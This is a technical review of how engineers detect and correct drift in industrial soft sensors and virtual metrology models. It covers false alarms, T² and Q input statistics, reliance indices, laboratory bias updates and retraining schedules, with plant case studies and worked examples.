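Trending and lower thresholds catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. In a hypothetical plant, a model checks 1,000 machines once a day, and ten of them develop faults in a year. If the model catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on one healthy check in 10,000, the year's 365,000 checks still produce about 36 false alarms, so four out of five alarms are false.

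Designers reduce false alerts by requiring a signal to repeat or persist. The EC225's vibration system raised an alert only when two of five consecutive readings exceeded the threshold, and the chip detector's 15-second rule filtered out loose particles. Every such rule delays true alerts or misses brief ones.

Harmless alarms can lead staff to discount a real one, as happened in the 2009 accident. The engineer knew that particles often followed a rotor-head change, and in most earlier cases he would have been right to discount them. The false vibration trend on the same day also drew attention to the wrong part of the gearbox, which may have contributed to the misunderstanding with the manufacturer.

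Checks introduced after an accident can produce false alarms. Regulators ordered inspections of the S-92's tail rotor bearing after the 2016 failure. Flight Safety Australia (2018) published a maintenance report on an S-92 whose temperature indicator had turned black. Tests had shown that these bearings tend to run hotter in their first 300 hours, and many high readings in service had not indicated damage. The remedy was still to replace the shaft. That is sensible on a helicopter, but if no one examines the old part, the false-alarm rate remains unknown.

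### Getting evidence without waiting for failures

Removed parts are the easiest evidence to get, and the helicopter manufacturer left most of it unused. Accident Investigation Board Norway found that fewer than 10 percent of the second-stage planet gears reached their intended operating time. Workshops rejected the rest earlier, mainly for dents, corrosion and pitting. The manufacturer did not analyze the rejected gears systematically and cut none open, so nobody knows whether some already had hidden cracks like the one that caused the 2016 accident. In an examination of nearly 500 used gears, almost all had dents or tiny pits.

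Inspecting parts that raised no alarm matters most because it reveals what the model misses. Suppose routine overhauls in the invented fleet find an average of five parts a year with damage the model did not flag, and that this average quadruples to 20 when the model deteriorates, as breakdowns do. Overhauls would find 11 or more such parts in about 1 percent of years before the deterioration and 99 percent of years after it. The manager would almost certainly see the change within a year, without waiting for more breakdowns.

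This works only if some parts come off for reasons unrelated to the model. A plant can leave some machines on a fixed replacement schedule, which protects them as well as before, and inspect their parts to see how much damage accumulates without an alarm. The sample has to be large, because if a tenth of the invented fleet stays on the schedule, those machines will develop only about one of the fleet's ten serious faults a year. Letting parts run to failure gives the best data, but it is acceptable only where a failure is cheap and harmless, such as on a pump with a spare beside it.

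Engineers can also run seeded-fault tests, in which they deliberately damage a part and run it on a test rig to see whether the system detects the damage. Out of 40 seeded faults, the invented model should detect about 36 when it is in good condition and 24 after it deteriorates, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. These tests reveal drift only if engineers repeat them on current equipment.

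Such tests cover only the failures that engineers think of. The AS332 L2's chip detector passed its certification test, in which a slowly degrading bearing shed enough particles to give adequate warning. The designers of the EC225 likewise assumed that a fatigued bearing would flake visibly before the gear broke. After the 2009 accident, the manufacturer began tests to study how the gear had failed. Because of the tests' aims, set-up and timing, nobody fully understood how poorly the detector caught particles until after the 2016 accident.

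Simulation can add faults that no rig has produced. Fink and colleagues describe models trained partly on failures simulated from physical equations, but they warn that the simulator's accuracy limits how well these models transfer to real machines. Testing a model on the same simulator would not reveal the errors it learned from that simulator.

Research on drift in these systems is at an early stage. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) review digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep synchronized with a physical machine and use to make decisions about it. They call for continual validation and drift detection as the machine changes. Their problems for future research include how to monitor drift when sensors measure only part of the machine's state. They also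 cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10 percent of digital-twin studies demonstrated feedback from the model to the machine.

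## Can the estimator's inputs reveal that its output is unreliable?

The inputs can reveal only some failures, but checking them is faster than waiting for a laboratory result or a breakdown. Most input checks compare current readings with the training data and raise a flag when the two differ. A flag means the model is working in unfamiliar conditions, where its estimate may or may not be wrong.

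### Two distances from the training data

The two standard statistics, T² and Q, rely on the fact that plant readings move together. On the invented column, trays 5 and 10 usually warm and cool at the same time, so a single pattern (both trays warmer or both cooler) describes most of their movement. With hundreds of readings, engineers find a few such patterns with principal component analysis, a method that looks for the directions in which the data vary most, or they take the combinations from a PLS model. They then calculate

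T² = t₁²/σ₁² + t₂²/σ₂² + …

Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Each t measures how far the current readings lie along one pattern, and σ² is the variance of that t in the training data. Each x is a reading, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and x̂ is the value the patterns alone would give it. T² grows when the readings lie unusually far along a familiar pattern, and Q grows when they depart from the patterns.

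Suppose that in the training data tray 5 averaged 62 degrees and tray 10 averaged 75, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that the correlation between them was 0.9. Let *a* be tray 5's distance from 62 and *b* be tray 10's distance from 75. One pattern is enough, and it gives both trays the same deviation, (*a* + *b*)/2. The formulas become

T² = (*a* + *b*)²/3.8

Q = (*a* − *b*)²/2

If the scatter is normally distributed, 99 percent of the training readings have a T² below 6.6, and 99 percent have a Q below 0.66.

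| Situation | Tray 5 | Tray 10 | T² | Q | Estimate (%) | True C5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running at a setpoint of 2.0 | 64 | 77 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Setpoint cut for a customer who wants purer LPG | 59 | 72 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75, if the straight line still holds |
| Tray 5 thermometer reads 3 degrees low | 63.6 | 78.6 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Heavier feed, setpoint of 1.5 | 60 | 83 | 9.5 | 50 | 1.5 | Unknown |
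| More propane in the feed | 64 | 77 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The thermometer fault is the six-week drift described earlier. Q passes its limit in the fourth week, when the thermometer reads about 1.7 degrees low. By then the LPG contains about 2.35 percent C5, so the warning comes late, but the estimate's own trend would never have given one.

The warning depends on comparing two temperatures. If the soft sensor and its monitor used only the tray 5 temperature, the controller would hold that reading constant, T² would not change, and there would be no relationship between temperatures to check.

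The purer LPG causes the opposite problem. Both trays are cooler than in any training reading, so T² exceeds its limit even though the estimate may be accurate. Ordinary scatter also causes false flags. One training reading in a hundred exceeds each limit, which is about 14 a day at one reading a minute, so a plant would have to wait for several in a row before acting.

### An ethylene column at Oita

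*Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring* (Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, 2003) describes how Showa Denko used T² and Q on an ethylene column at its Oita plant. The column separates ethylene from ethane, and model predictive control keeps the ethane left in the product close to its upper limit. A process gas chromatograph measures the ethane, but its results are sometimes wrong.

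The soft sensor is a PLS model with 17 process variables, including temperatures, pressures, flows and the ethane content of the feed. It uses each variable's current value and 19 earlier ones, from 5 to 275 minutes back, because the history of a slow column helps to predict its product. PLS condenses the resulting 340 inputs into 20 combinations. The engineers fitted the model to data from December 2001 to February 2002, after removing periods of abnormal operation and faulty instruments.

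The monitor computes T² from the 20 combinations and Q from the 340 inputs. The limits, meant to cover 99 percent of normal operation, were 200 for T² and 100 for Q. If the 20 combinations were independent and normally distributed, the 99 percent limit for T² would be about 38. The actual limit is presumably higher because extreme values are much more common in the plant data than in a normal distribution.

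The team compared the estimates with the chromatograph over three periods of three to six weeks, in November 2001, in May and June 2002, and in August 2002. The relative error was below 10 percent almost all the time. The exception was about 100 hours in the second period, when something went wrong and operators changed the running conditions considerably. The estimate failed, and T² and Q both rose far above their limits. At other times, large errors also tended to coincide with a high T² or Q, and the statistics spiked when the load on the column increased.

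Before the August period, the company installed an improved control system that ran the column closer to its optimum. T² was higher in August than in November, but the soft sensor's errors stayed small. Kamohara and colleagues take this as evidence that the soft sensor works over a wide range of conditions. The result also shows the weakness of T² as an alarm, since a plant that stopped using the estimate whenever T² rose would have rejected a good one in August.

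The data came from the working plant, but the November period came before the training data, so that part must have been a replay of old readings. Kamohara and colleagues report that the soft sensor and the monitor functioned successfully, but they do not say how many alarms there were or describe a case in which someone set an estimate aside because of an alarm.

### Using the soft sensor to check the chromatograph

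The engineers also used the soft sensor to detect faults in the chromatograph, assuming that the soft sensor is reliable whenever the operating condition looks normal. They wrote four rules that use T² and Q to judge whether the operating condition is good or bad.

| Gap between chromatograph and soft sensor | Operating condition | Verdict on the chromatograph |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Good | Good |
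| Small | Bad | Good, but unclear |
| Large | Good | Bad |
| Large | Bad | Good |

The third rule is sensible when an instrument fails, but it is the risky one because relationship drift produces the same combination of normal readings and a large gap. If more propane entered the invented column, and the column had a chromatograph, this rule would send a technician to repair a working instrument while the controller kept using the wrong estimate. The SABIC engineer who attributed most disagreements to the laboratory reasoned similarly. If the technician finds nothing wrong, the soft sensor becomes the more likely cause.

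The fourth rule assumes that the chromatograph keeps working during an upset. This is usually reasonable, but an upset can also disturb an analyzer.

### When the readings do not change

No check on those two temperatures can catch the case in the last row of the column table. T² is 4.2 and Q is 0 both before and after the extra propane raises the true C5 to 2.6 percent. A more sophisticated statistic would also stay the same, because the two temperatures do not change.

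A monitor might detect more changes if it also used instruments that the estimator does not. For example, extra propane leaving the top of the column could raise the flow of LPG, so a monitor that includes this flow could detect a change that the two temperatures miss. Some changes will still not affect any instrument reading in the plant.

Without true outcomes to compare against, a drift detector can find only drift that involves the inputs, according to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025).

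Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this limit on credit scoring, where a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a loan was good. The study altered stored records of 1.37 million loans spanning 11 years in several ways, and ran four monitors that tracked the inputs, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence. The monitors responded when an alteration changed the inputs, but none of them changed at all, in any time window, when it changed only the relationship between inputs and outcomes. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors uses outcomes, but it confirms that combining several input checks does not remove the limit.

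False alarms were a problem in the same experiment. Solozobov compared each time window with a fixed reference period, and in the later windows ordinary change over the years had already pushed the combined score to its maximum. A plant that compares this year's readings with a training set from ten years ago could have an alarm that is always on.

Input checks can miss a wrong estimate for weeks. In *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance* (2015), Chen, Castillo and colleagues at McMaster University and Dow Chemical studied a process with three distillation columns. The laboratory measured the final product about every six hours, and a PLS soft sensor estimated it from four process variables. They fitted the model to 735 samples from January 2011 to February 2012 and tested it on the next 750, up to May 2013. Without updates, the model's estimates were clearly offset from the laboratory's values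 over the first 320 test samples, but the input checks, T² and Q, indicated an abnormal condition only between about the 140th and 160th. At six hours a sample, the offset lasted at least 80 days.

Chen and colleagues therefore use T² and Q only to recognize abnormal operation, during which engineers should not retrain the model. To detect a changed relationship, they use a separate index calculated from laboratory results. They list no effective index for errors in the laboratory analysis itself and assume that the laboratory is right.

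A similar division appears in Shahid, Zabiri and Taqvi (2025), in *An embedded KPI-based advisory framework for monitoring and diagnosis*. Their system looks at how often T² and Q exceed their limits, whether the excess persists, and whether the soft sensor's R² recovers afterward. They tried it on a simulated pilot-scale distillation column:

- After short disturbances, T² detected 7 percent and Q 8 percent, and R² recovered quickly, so the model needed no update.
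- During long process faults, both rates were about 19 percent and R² did not recover, so the advice was to investigate the plant.
- When the model itself was at fault, Q showed a persistent bias of 67 percent, and the advice was to retrain the model or revise its inputs.

Calculating R² requires laboratory reference measurements, so this check no longer relies on inputs alone. Those measurements provide part of its ability to distinguish a faulty plant from a faulty model.

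### A second model and the reliance index

Chip factories have the same problem with virtual metrology. *Evaluating Reliance Level of a Virtual Metrology System* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2008) proposes running a second model of a different kind and measuring how closely the two agree. A patent first filed in Taiwan in 2006, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, sets out the calculation.

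Engineers fit a neural network and an ordinary linear regression to the same past wafers. For each new wafer, the software expresses both estimates in standard deviations of the measured values and centers a bell curve with standard deviation 1 on each. The reliance index is the area the two curves share. It is 1 when the estimates are identical, 0.80 when they are half a standard deviation apart, 0.62 at one standard deviation and 0.32 at two.

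In the invented deposition machine, suppose the measured thickness averages 100 nanometers with a standard deviation of 2. If the neural network estimates 101 and the regression 99, they are one standard deviation apart and the index is 0.62. The engineers choose the largest error they can accept, say 3 nanometers, and set the threshold at 0.45, the index for two estimates that far apart. The estimate passes because its index is above the threshold.

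The regression is standing in for a real measurement, and it can be wrong too. The patent therefore adds a global similarity index, which measures how far the wafer's sensor data lie from the past data. It is a close relative of T² that uses all the inputs instead of a few patterns. Its usual threshold is two to three times the largest value in the past data. The two indices together switch on a colored light:

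| Do the two models agree? | Are the sensor data familiar? | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Green |
| Yes | No | Blue: check the unusual inputs before trusting the estimate |
| No | Yes | Yellow: the estimate may be wrong, or the regression may be |
| No | No | Red: the estimate is unreliable |

The patent's example uses data on 125 wafers, with 24 machine parameters for each. The first 100 wafers train the models. The method adjusts the models using the 101st wafer, the only one measured in its cassette of 25, and then evaluates the other 24. It gave 21 green lights, two red and one blue. For one of the red wafers, the 13th parameter deviated most, so an engineer could check that parameter first.

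Those 24 wafers had no real measurements, so the example shows how the index works but not that the red estimates were worse than the green ones. A work by Zeng, also titled *Evaluating Reliance Level of a Virtual Metrology System*, gives an example from etching equipment in a Taiwanese 300-millimeter wafer factory and concludes that the method can be used on production equipment.

The index is useful because a curve and a straight line that agree within the training data tend to separate outside it. They will not separate if the relationship changes while the sensor data stay the same. Suppose the chamber changes in a way that no sensor registers, and both models, having learned from the same wafers, estimate 98 nanometers for a film that is really 100. The index is 1 and the light is green. Solozobov's list of monitoring methods names this weakness of comparing models, which is that they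 may all degrade identically. (Nuclear plants cross-check redundant sensors on a similar principle, and the rules for that come up with the regulators.)

Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Run-to-Run Control Utilizing Virtual Metrology With Reliance Index*, used both indices in the control loop. They argue that an unreliable virtual measurement may be worse for the controller than none, as it was in the deposition example. They tested the scheme in five randomly generated simulations, each of a machine after maintenance, but not on a production line.

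### Uncertainty as a guide to what to measure

Some models output an uncertainty with each estimate. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which bases its estimate for a new wafer mainly on past wafers with similar sensor data. It also outputs a standard deviation, which is larger when there are fewer similar wafers.

A factory can use the estimator's uncertainty to decide which wafers to measure. Han, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods*, built a Gaussian process that starts with few measurements, updates as new ones arrive, and triggers more when its uncertainty justifies them. On a recorded public dataset from wafer polishing, it followed drift and sudden shifts while needing fewer measurements to stay accurate. Li and colleagues describe similar work by Lin and others, who select wafers by uncertainty after process conditions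 change and use the new measurements to adjust a pretrained model.

Measuring the wafers with the most uncertain predictions is better than measuring every 25th wafer if the main danger is unfamiliar sensor data, but it is poor at detecting relationship drift. Once a Gaussian process's settings are fixed, its standard deviation depends on the sensor data of past wafers but not on their measured results, so large errors in past predictions would not raise it. A factory that measures only its most uncertain wafers will seldom measure those with ordinary sensor data, so it may take longer to notice a change affecting them than it would with random sampling.

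*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method that uses part of the measurement budget on conditions close to those where the model has been wrong before. The chance of selecting a past case is proportional to its squared error, so a case with an error of 3 nanometers would be nine times as likely to lead to a new measurement as one with an error of 1 nanometer. The method uses the rest of the budget on conditions that nobody has measured for a long time, however confident the model is about them. Control charts then track the largest errors and their spread.

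On artificial data and in a case study of UK electricity prices, the method needed fewer measurements than its competitors to detect drift confined to one region of the inputs. It still needs measurements, so it can only make better use of the laboratory's time. It would be sensible for a chip factory to reserve some measurements for wafers that look normal.

Low uncertainty also does not guarantee that an estimate is physically possible. Ballester, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Piezoresistive Strain Sensing Through Physical Limits and Uncertainty Monitoring*, worked on stretchable sensors for wearable devices and soft robots, in which a Gaussian process converts a wire's electrical resistance into strain, the fraction by which it has stretched. They combine three numbers between 0 and 1:

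risk = 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Here *u* rises with the model's uncertainty, *p*₁ is the probability that the strain exceeds the wire's limit, and *p*₂ is the probability that the wire is stretching too fast. If *u* is 0.1, *p*₁ is 0.6 and *p*₂ is 0, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, although the model is fairly confident. In laboratory tests, the monitor detected 95 percent of out-of-range conditions and all the abnormal ones. In the tests with the wire, the abnormal conditions were added noise, a break and metal fatigue.

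Physical limits can also expose bad estimates in process plants. Syncrude's operators applied one when they did not believe a water content below zero. Such limits catch only impossible values, however. An LPG estimate of 2.0 percent C5 is physically possible, so it would pass the check even if it were wrong.

### Drift weighted by its effect on the estimate

T² and Q do not distinguish between a 1-degree change on tray 5 and a 1-degree change on tray 10, but the soft sensor's weight on tray 5 is four times as large. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) builds on this difference. For a fixed model whose inputs drift, the danger depends on the speed of the inputs multiplied by the model's steepness in the direction they move. Inputs can move a long way without harm if the model is flat in that direction.

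Landers turns this into a bound on how much the model's expected error can vary over a period of length *T*:

variance of expected error ≤ (β²*T*/π²) × ∫ average of (steepness × speed)² d*t*

The constant β limits how much the expected error can change when the estimate changes by a given amount. The integral adds up the squared product of steepness and speed over the whole period.

The bound assumes that the error changes only through changes in the estimate. In simulations where the true relationship also varied along the inputs' path, the bound failed in all 400 runs. A second version in Landers, which adds a term to the bound, held. However, that term depends on how the true relationship varies, and a plant would need reference measurements to determine this.

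The monitoring index derived from the theory is the squared speed of the average input multiplied by the squared steepness. Landers tested it on recorded public data from air-quality sensors in an Italian city and on electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. A short rolling average of the index had a weak rank correlation, 0.31 to 0.35, with the next change in error. The electricity record had only six monthly blocks.

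The idea worked better for training models. Landers trained on stored data from 16 gas sensors that aged over three years, penalizing steepness in the directions the sensors had already drifted. Average accuracy across five gases in the later batches rose from 58 to 68 percent.

A control loop makes the index less reliable. On the invented column, the controller keeps the estimate at its setpoint, so the inputs can settle only in combinations that leave the estimate unchanged. With the heavier feed, the changes in the two tray readings cancel out in the formula, so an index built from the averages before and after the change would be zero. Q, which ignores the soft sensor's weights, is 50 for the same readings, about 75 times its limit.

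## Do laboratory checks and model updates keep an estimator accurate?

Laboratory results can correct drift that no input check would reveal, such as the extra propane in the invented column's feed. But they arrive infrequently, and the sample may be wrong, or out of date by the time the software applies the correction. Engineers use the results to make a bias update or to refit the model's weights. Either method usually reduces the error but can make a good estimate worse.

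### What a bias update does to the error

Quelhas and Pinto (2009), in *Soft sensor models*, concluded that shifting an estimate to match every new laboratory result brings the average error to zero in the long run but doubles the variance. Variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average.

The doubling happens because an updated estimate contains both the model's current error and its error when the technician drew the sample, which the update subtracts. If the two errors are unrelated, their variances add.

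The refinery case is a soft sensor for the LPG from a debutanizer, built on data from simulation software. In one version, the model's only errors came from changes in the feed, which took one of three compositions at random. Without updates, the estimate was right when the feed was the normal one, a third of the time, and otherwise off by roughly one step in either direction. With full updates, the error became the difference between the current feed and the feed at the last sample, so it could reach two steps.

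Quelhas and Pinto therefore suggest applying only part of each correction. They scale the average error and the variance so that both count equally, and the best weight is then one half.

Their formula leaves out any connection between the error now and the error at the time of the sample, and their simulation draws each new feed at random, so there was no connection to leave out. In a real refinery a feed lasts for days, and a thermometer that reads low this morning will read low this afternoon. Let *b* be the model's average error without updates, *s* the standard deviation of its errors, *r* the correlation between the error at the sample and the error now, and *w* the fraction of the correction applied. Then

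mean squared error = (1 − *w*)²*b*² + *s*²(1 + *w*² − 2*wr*)

The table gives the result for *s* = 1.

| Average error *b* | Correlation *r* | No update (*w* = 0) | Half (*w* = 0.5) | Full (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The first row supports a weight of one half. In the fourth row, the model has no bias and its errors are unrelated to each other, so any update makes the estimates worse. Full updating reduces the variance only if *r* is above 0.5. The best weight is (*b*² + *rs*²)/(*b*² + *s*²), which approaches 1 when the bias is large compared with the scatter or when errors persist.

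On the invented column, the correction is four hours old when the laboratory reports at ten in the morning and 28 hours old when the next result arrives. Suppose the correlation *r* between errors *t* hours apart is e^(−*t*/24). At ten in the morning *r* is 0.85, and a full update cuts the variance by about 70 percent. By half past ten that night *r* has fallen to 0.5 and the benefit is gone. By the next morning the variance is 38 percent higher than it would have been without an update. Syncrude's froth pipeline, with a result every hour and a half, suited bias updating much better than a column with one sample a day.

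### Telling a bias from a bad day

In the short article *To b(ias) or not to b(ias)*, control consultant Friedman (2008) argues that never updating an estimator is wrong because instruments go off calibration, and that updating it every day on the laboratory's result is equally bad.

Plants have traditionally compromised by applying a fixed fraction *K* of each discrepancy, typically about 0.35. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, calls this flawed because part of every random laboratory error still ends up in the estimate. He calculates that this increases the error variance by a factor of 1 + *K*², or 12 percent. That figure counts only the newest result, but the bias term also retains traces of earlier ones, so the increase is 21 percent if the errors are independent.

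King prefers to add up the discrepancies and look at the slope of the running total, known as a CUSUM. Random errors cancel, so the total stays roughly level. A bias makes it climb or fall steadily, and the slope is the size of the bias. In this invented record, the soft sensor starts reading 0.3 points low on day 6:

| Day | Laboratory minus estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
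| 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The total rises 1.5 points in five days, or 0.3 a day. An engineer who used only the latest result would have chosen a correction anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. King's example uses six results, and he points out that six results with *K* at 0.35 would have applied only 92 percent of the correction anyway. After each correction, the software must apply it to the stored estimates from before the change. Otherwise the old discrepancies stay in the total and the next calculation corrects them again.

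*Automatic inferential bias adjustment* (Maloney, 2017), an honours thesis at Murdoch University in Australia, describes an alumina refinery that has used a version of this, changing the bias only when the running total passes a fixed trigger. In simulation, a trigger set at a multiple of the process's standard deviation reduced the average error on all five of the refinery's digestion units. When Maloney tuned the settings for the lowest average error, the best ones no longer amounted to a CUSUM.

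After a known change, correcting the bias promptly is better than waiting for several results. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, a help page for its soft-sensor software, recommends smoothing bias changes to avoid disturbing a control loop, but allows a faster or full update after a change of grade or plant setup. Similarly, the formula for the best weight gives 0.9, close to a full update, when the bias is three times the scatter and there is no correlation.

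### When the reference measurement is wrong

All of this assumes that laboratory results are correct apart from some scatter. Plants usually assume the same, but Kano and Ogawa object that analyzers are not always reliable. If a sampling line blocks, for example, the analyzer keeps measuring old material. The standards body ASTM (2021) begins its guide to comparing plant analyzers with laboratory tests by assuming that the sampling system is fit for use and that the errors of the analyzer and the laboratory test are stable.

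An error in a laboratory result becomes an error in the product when the controller acts on the updated estimate. If the true C5 content is 2.0 percent and the laboratory reports 2.3, a full update raises the estimate by 0.3, and the controller adds reflux until the true value is 1.7. The C5 content stays there until the next laboratory result, a day later.

An accurate sample can also cause a wrong correction if its time is recorded incorrectly. King notes that laboratory databases often record the scheduled time of a sample instead of the actual time. Suppose the refinery lowers the setpoint from 2.0 to 1.7 at 6:30, and the technician who was due at 6:00 draws the sample at 8:00. The laboratory correctly reports 1.7. The software compares this with the 6:00 estimate, which was 2.0, and subtracts 0.3 from a soft sensor that had no error. The controller then brings the true C5 back up to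 2.0 while the screen shows 1.7. Such mistakes largely average out over several hundred training samples, but a bias update may depend on a single sample.

King recommends a simple remedy used in pharmaceutical plants. A switch on the sampling point logs the time when someone draws a sample, and a printer produces a label to scan, which also prevents mix-ups. An online analyzer responds more slowly than the soft sensor, so the two disagree during every disturbance even if both are accurate. King suggests delaying and smoothing a copy of the estimate until it responds as slowly as the analyzer, then comparing that copy with the analyzer's reading.

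At Sasol, Küsel and colleagues had unreliable sample times for the laboratory results from two debutanizers, and the analyzer on the columns' combined butane product read low. They rescaled the analyzer's readings to match laboratory results for the same stream. They then averaged the two columns' soft sensor estimates, weighted by flow, and delayed the average to allow for the vessels between the columns and the analyzer. They compared this average with the rescaled reading and assigned each soft sensor a share of the discrepancy in proportion to its column's flow.

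The division of the correction between the two estimates is a guess. Suppose the flows are equal, the first column's sensor reads 0.4 points low and the second's is right. The blend is 0.2 low, so the method raises both estimates by 0.2. The blend then agrees with the analyzer, but the first estimate is still 0.2 low and the second is now 0.2 high. Küsel and colleagues' published comparison covers almost 12 days without the bias correction, so it shows how well the blended estimate follows the analyzer but not how well the correction works.

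Most case studies of model updating clean the update data beforehand, according to *Improving process monitoring and modeling of batch-type plasma etching tools*, a dissertation that uses etching data from Texas Instruments. They therefore do not test how updating handles the faults and outliers that would reach the model in a working plant. The dissertation's method screens each incoming update and separates harmless noise from outliers. In a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Sharma (2015) found that the two most common updating methods, recursive and moving-window least squares, are not robust to outliers, and proposed a more cautious one.

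### Refitting only when the model stops matching

A bias update cannot correct a wrong weight, so engineers eventually have to refit the model. Chen and colleagues, who studied Dow's three distillation columns, wanted to refit only when necessary. Their software uses a Kalman filter, a procedure that revises a running estimate with each new measurement, to track which weights would best fit the recent laboratory results. It uses these weights only for comparison with the soft sensor's current weights, and computes an index of the difference, scaled by its normal variation.

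When the index exceeds its limit for a set number of consecutive results, the software refits the PLS model to 20 new samples and 20 old ones spaced evenly through the training data. It does not refit during periods that T² and Q flag as abnormal. The index also exceeded its limit during the one such period, so without this rule the model would have been refitted to roughly five days of data from a faulty plant.

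Chen and colleagues compared this with recursive PLS, which updates the weights after every laboratory result and discounts older data by 10 percent each time. The scores cover the 750 test samples, and the first column gives the root mean square error.

| Strategy | Error | Average percentage error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.750 | 15.8% | 61% |
| Ten triggered updates | 0.644 | 12.9% | 71% |
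| Update at every sample | 0.630 | 11.6% | 72% |

Ten updates in 15 months gave most of the improvement that 750 updates did. But the soft sensor was still not very good under either strategy, since about 85 percent of the original error remained. Chen and colleagues chose the 20 samples and the 10 percent discount because these values gave the best predictions, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

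They prefer the triggered method, although it is slightly less accurate, because the recursive model's weights oscillated and changed sign. They argue that this makes the model hard to interpret, since a reading that has historically risen with the product should not count against it for a few samples. A sign change would do more harm in a control loop. If the invented column's weight on the tray 5 temperature turned negative, a warming tray would lower the estimate, the controller would cut the reflux, and the tray would warm further.

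The sign changes are unsurprising because, with a 10 percent discount, the model is effectively fitting four weights and a constant to about ten samples, or two and a half days of data.

### Abrupt changes and local models

Recursive updating showed another weakness on a column that separates cracked gasoline at Showa Denko's Oita plant. The laboratory measures the aromatic content (benzene, toluene and similar compounds) about once a day. Kano and Ogawa compared two soft sensors over 300 days in 2007. One was the recursive PLS model mentioned earlier, which became biased after the compressor pressure changed around day 100. Its root mean square error over the whole period was 1.33 percentage points.

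The other, a just-in-time sensor that fits a local model for each estimate, had an error of 0.90. It looked for stored samples with readings close to the current ones, and used Q to check whether the readings moved together in the same way. The second check is meant to help because close samples can come from different operating regimes, and distant samples can follow the same relationship. On the invented column, trays at 59 and 72 degrees are far from the usual 64 and 77 but fit the same pattern, so a model fitted to one set would probably work for the other.

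Local models can only draw on conditions in their store. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to the just-in-time approach in general, and it applies to the first days after any change that is new to the plant. The Showa Denko sensor added each new laboratory result to its store, so after the pressure change it would have had to wait for results like any other method. It had an advantage if the store held older samples with a similar relationship.

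### Retraining on a schedule

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, reached a different recommendation from Chen and colleagues. Gao's team all worked for the Merck Group, which makes formulated chemicals for chip factories. Their model predicts a batch's quality from the properties of its raw materials, so that the plant can choose a suitable combination before production starts. They replayed about 1,200 batches from five years, during which the data drifted gradually and also shifted suddenly when one supplier moved production to another site.

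The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They varied how often they retrained it, whether they trained on the last 100 batches or all earlier ones, and whether they retuned the number and depth of the trees each time. They counted a prediction as poor if its error exceeded half the width of the control limits.

Retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days, helped most, while retraining every 100 batches, or about twice a year, helped only marginally. The size of the gain depends on the measure. In one comparison, out-of-range predictions fell by about 80 percent, but in another the share of poor predictions fell by only 25 to 30 percent after the sudden shift and by 10 to 15 percent under gradual drift.

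Infrequent retraining on a short window could be worse than not retraining. Under gradual drift, models retrained every 100 batches on the last 100 made up to 40 percent more predictions in some of the bad categories than a model that was never updated. Retraining on an expanding window gave steadier results. Gao and colleagues suggest that a long window helps when patterns recur, as with seasons or filter changes, and a short one when the old conditions will not return.

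Their advice to skip retuning is less well supported than the rest. Retuning made little difference to mediocre predictions but cut poor ones by a further 10 to 20 percentage points. They rejected it because it took 40 to 60 percent more training time and poor predictions are a minority. But they write that retraining on about 100 rows takes very little computing, and the poor predictions are the ones that lead to bad batches. Better reasons to skip retuning are that its benefit varied a lot and that it requires holding back some scarce data. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) offers some support for skipping it, since models with parameters retuned online generally predicted no better than models tuned once beforehand.

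Gao and colleagues did not test a triggered strategy. They argue that a trigger responds only after predictions have gone wrong, that thresholds are hard to set with few observations, and that a schedule is easier to plan around. Because accuracy improved steadily with more frequent updates, they infer that triggers would bring no further benefit. Updating at every sample also gave the lowest error on the Dow record, though by only 2 percent.

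The disagreement comes partly from the type of model. A random forest predicts averages of past results, so a few odd samples cannot push its predictions outside the range of results it has learned from, and it has no weights whose signs can flip. The Merck model also advises on raw materials a few times a week rather than moving a valve every minute. A plant with a linear soft sensor in a fast loop has more reason to follow Chen and colleagues.

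### Letting a language model read the shift log

A laboratory result shows the size of an error but not its cause, which is often recorded elsewhere in the plant. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, a large language model reads the operating logs, maintenance records and some diagnostics at the start of each operating period. It then estimates the direction and strength of five possible problems, with a confidence for each: a fixed offset in the readings, a change of scale, a hidden change in load, a faster or slower response, and a change in how the readings relate to the product.

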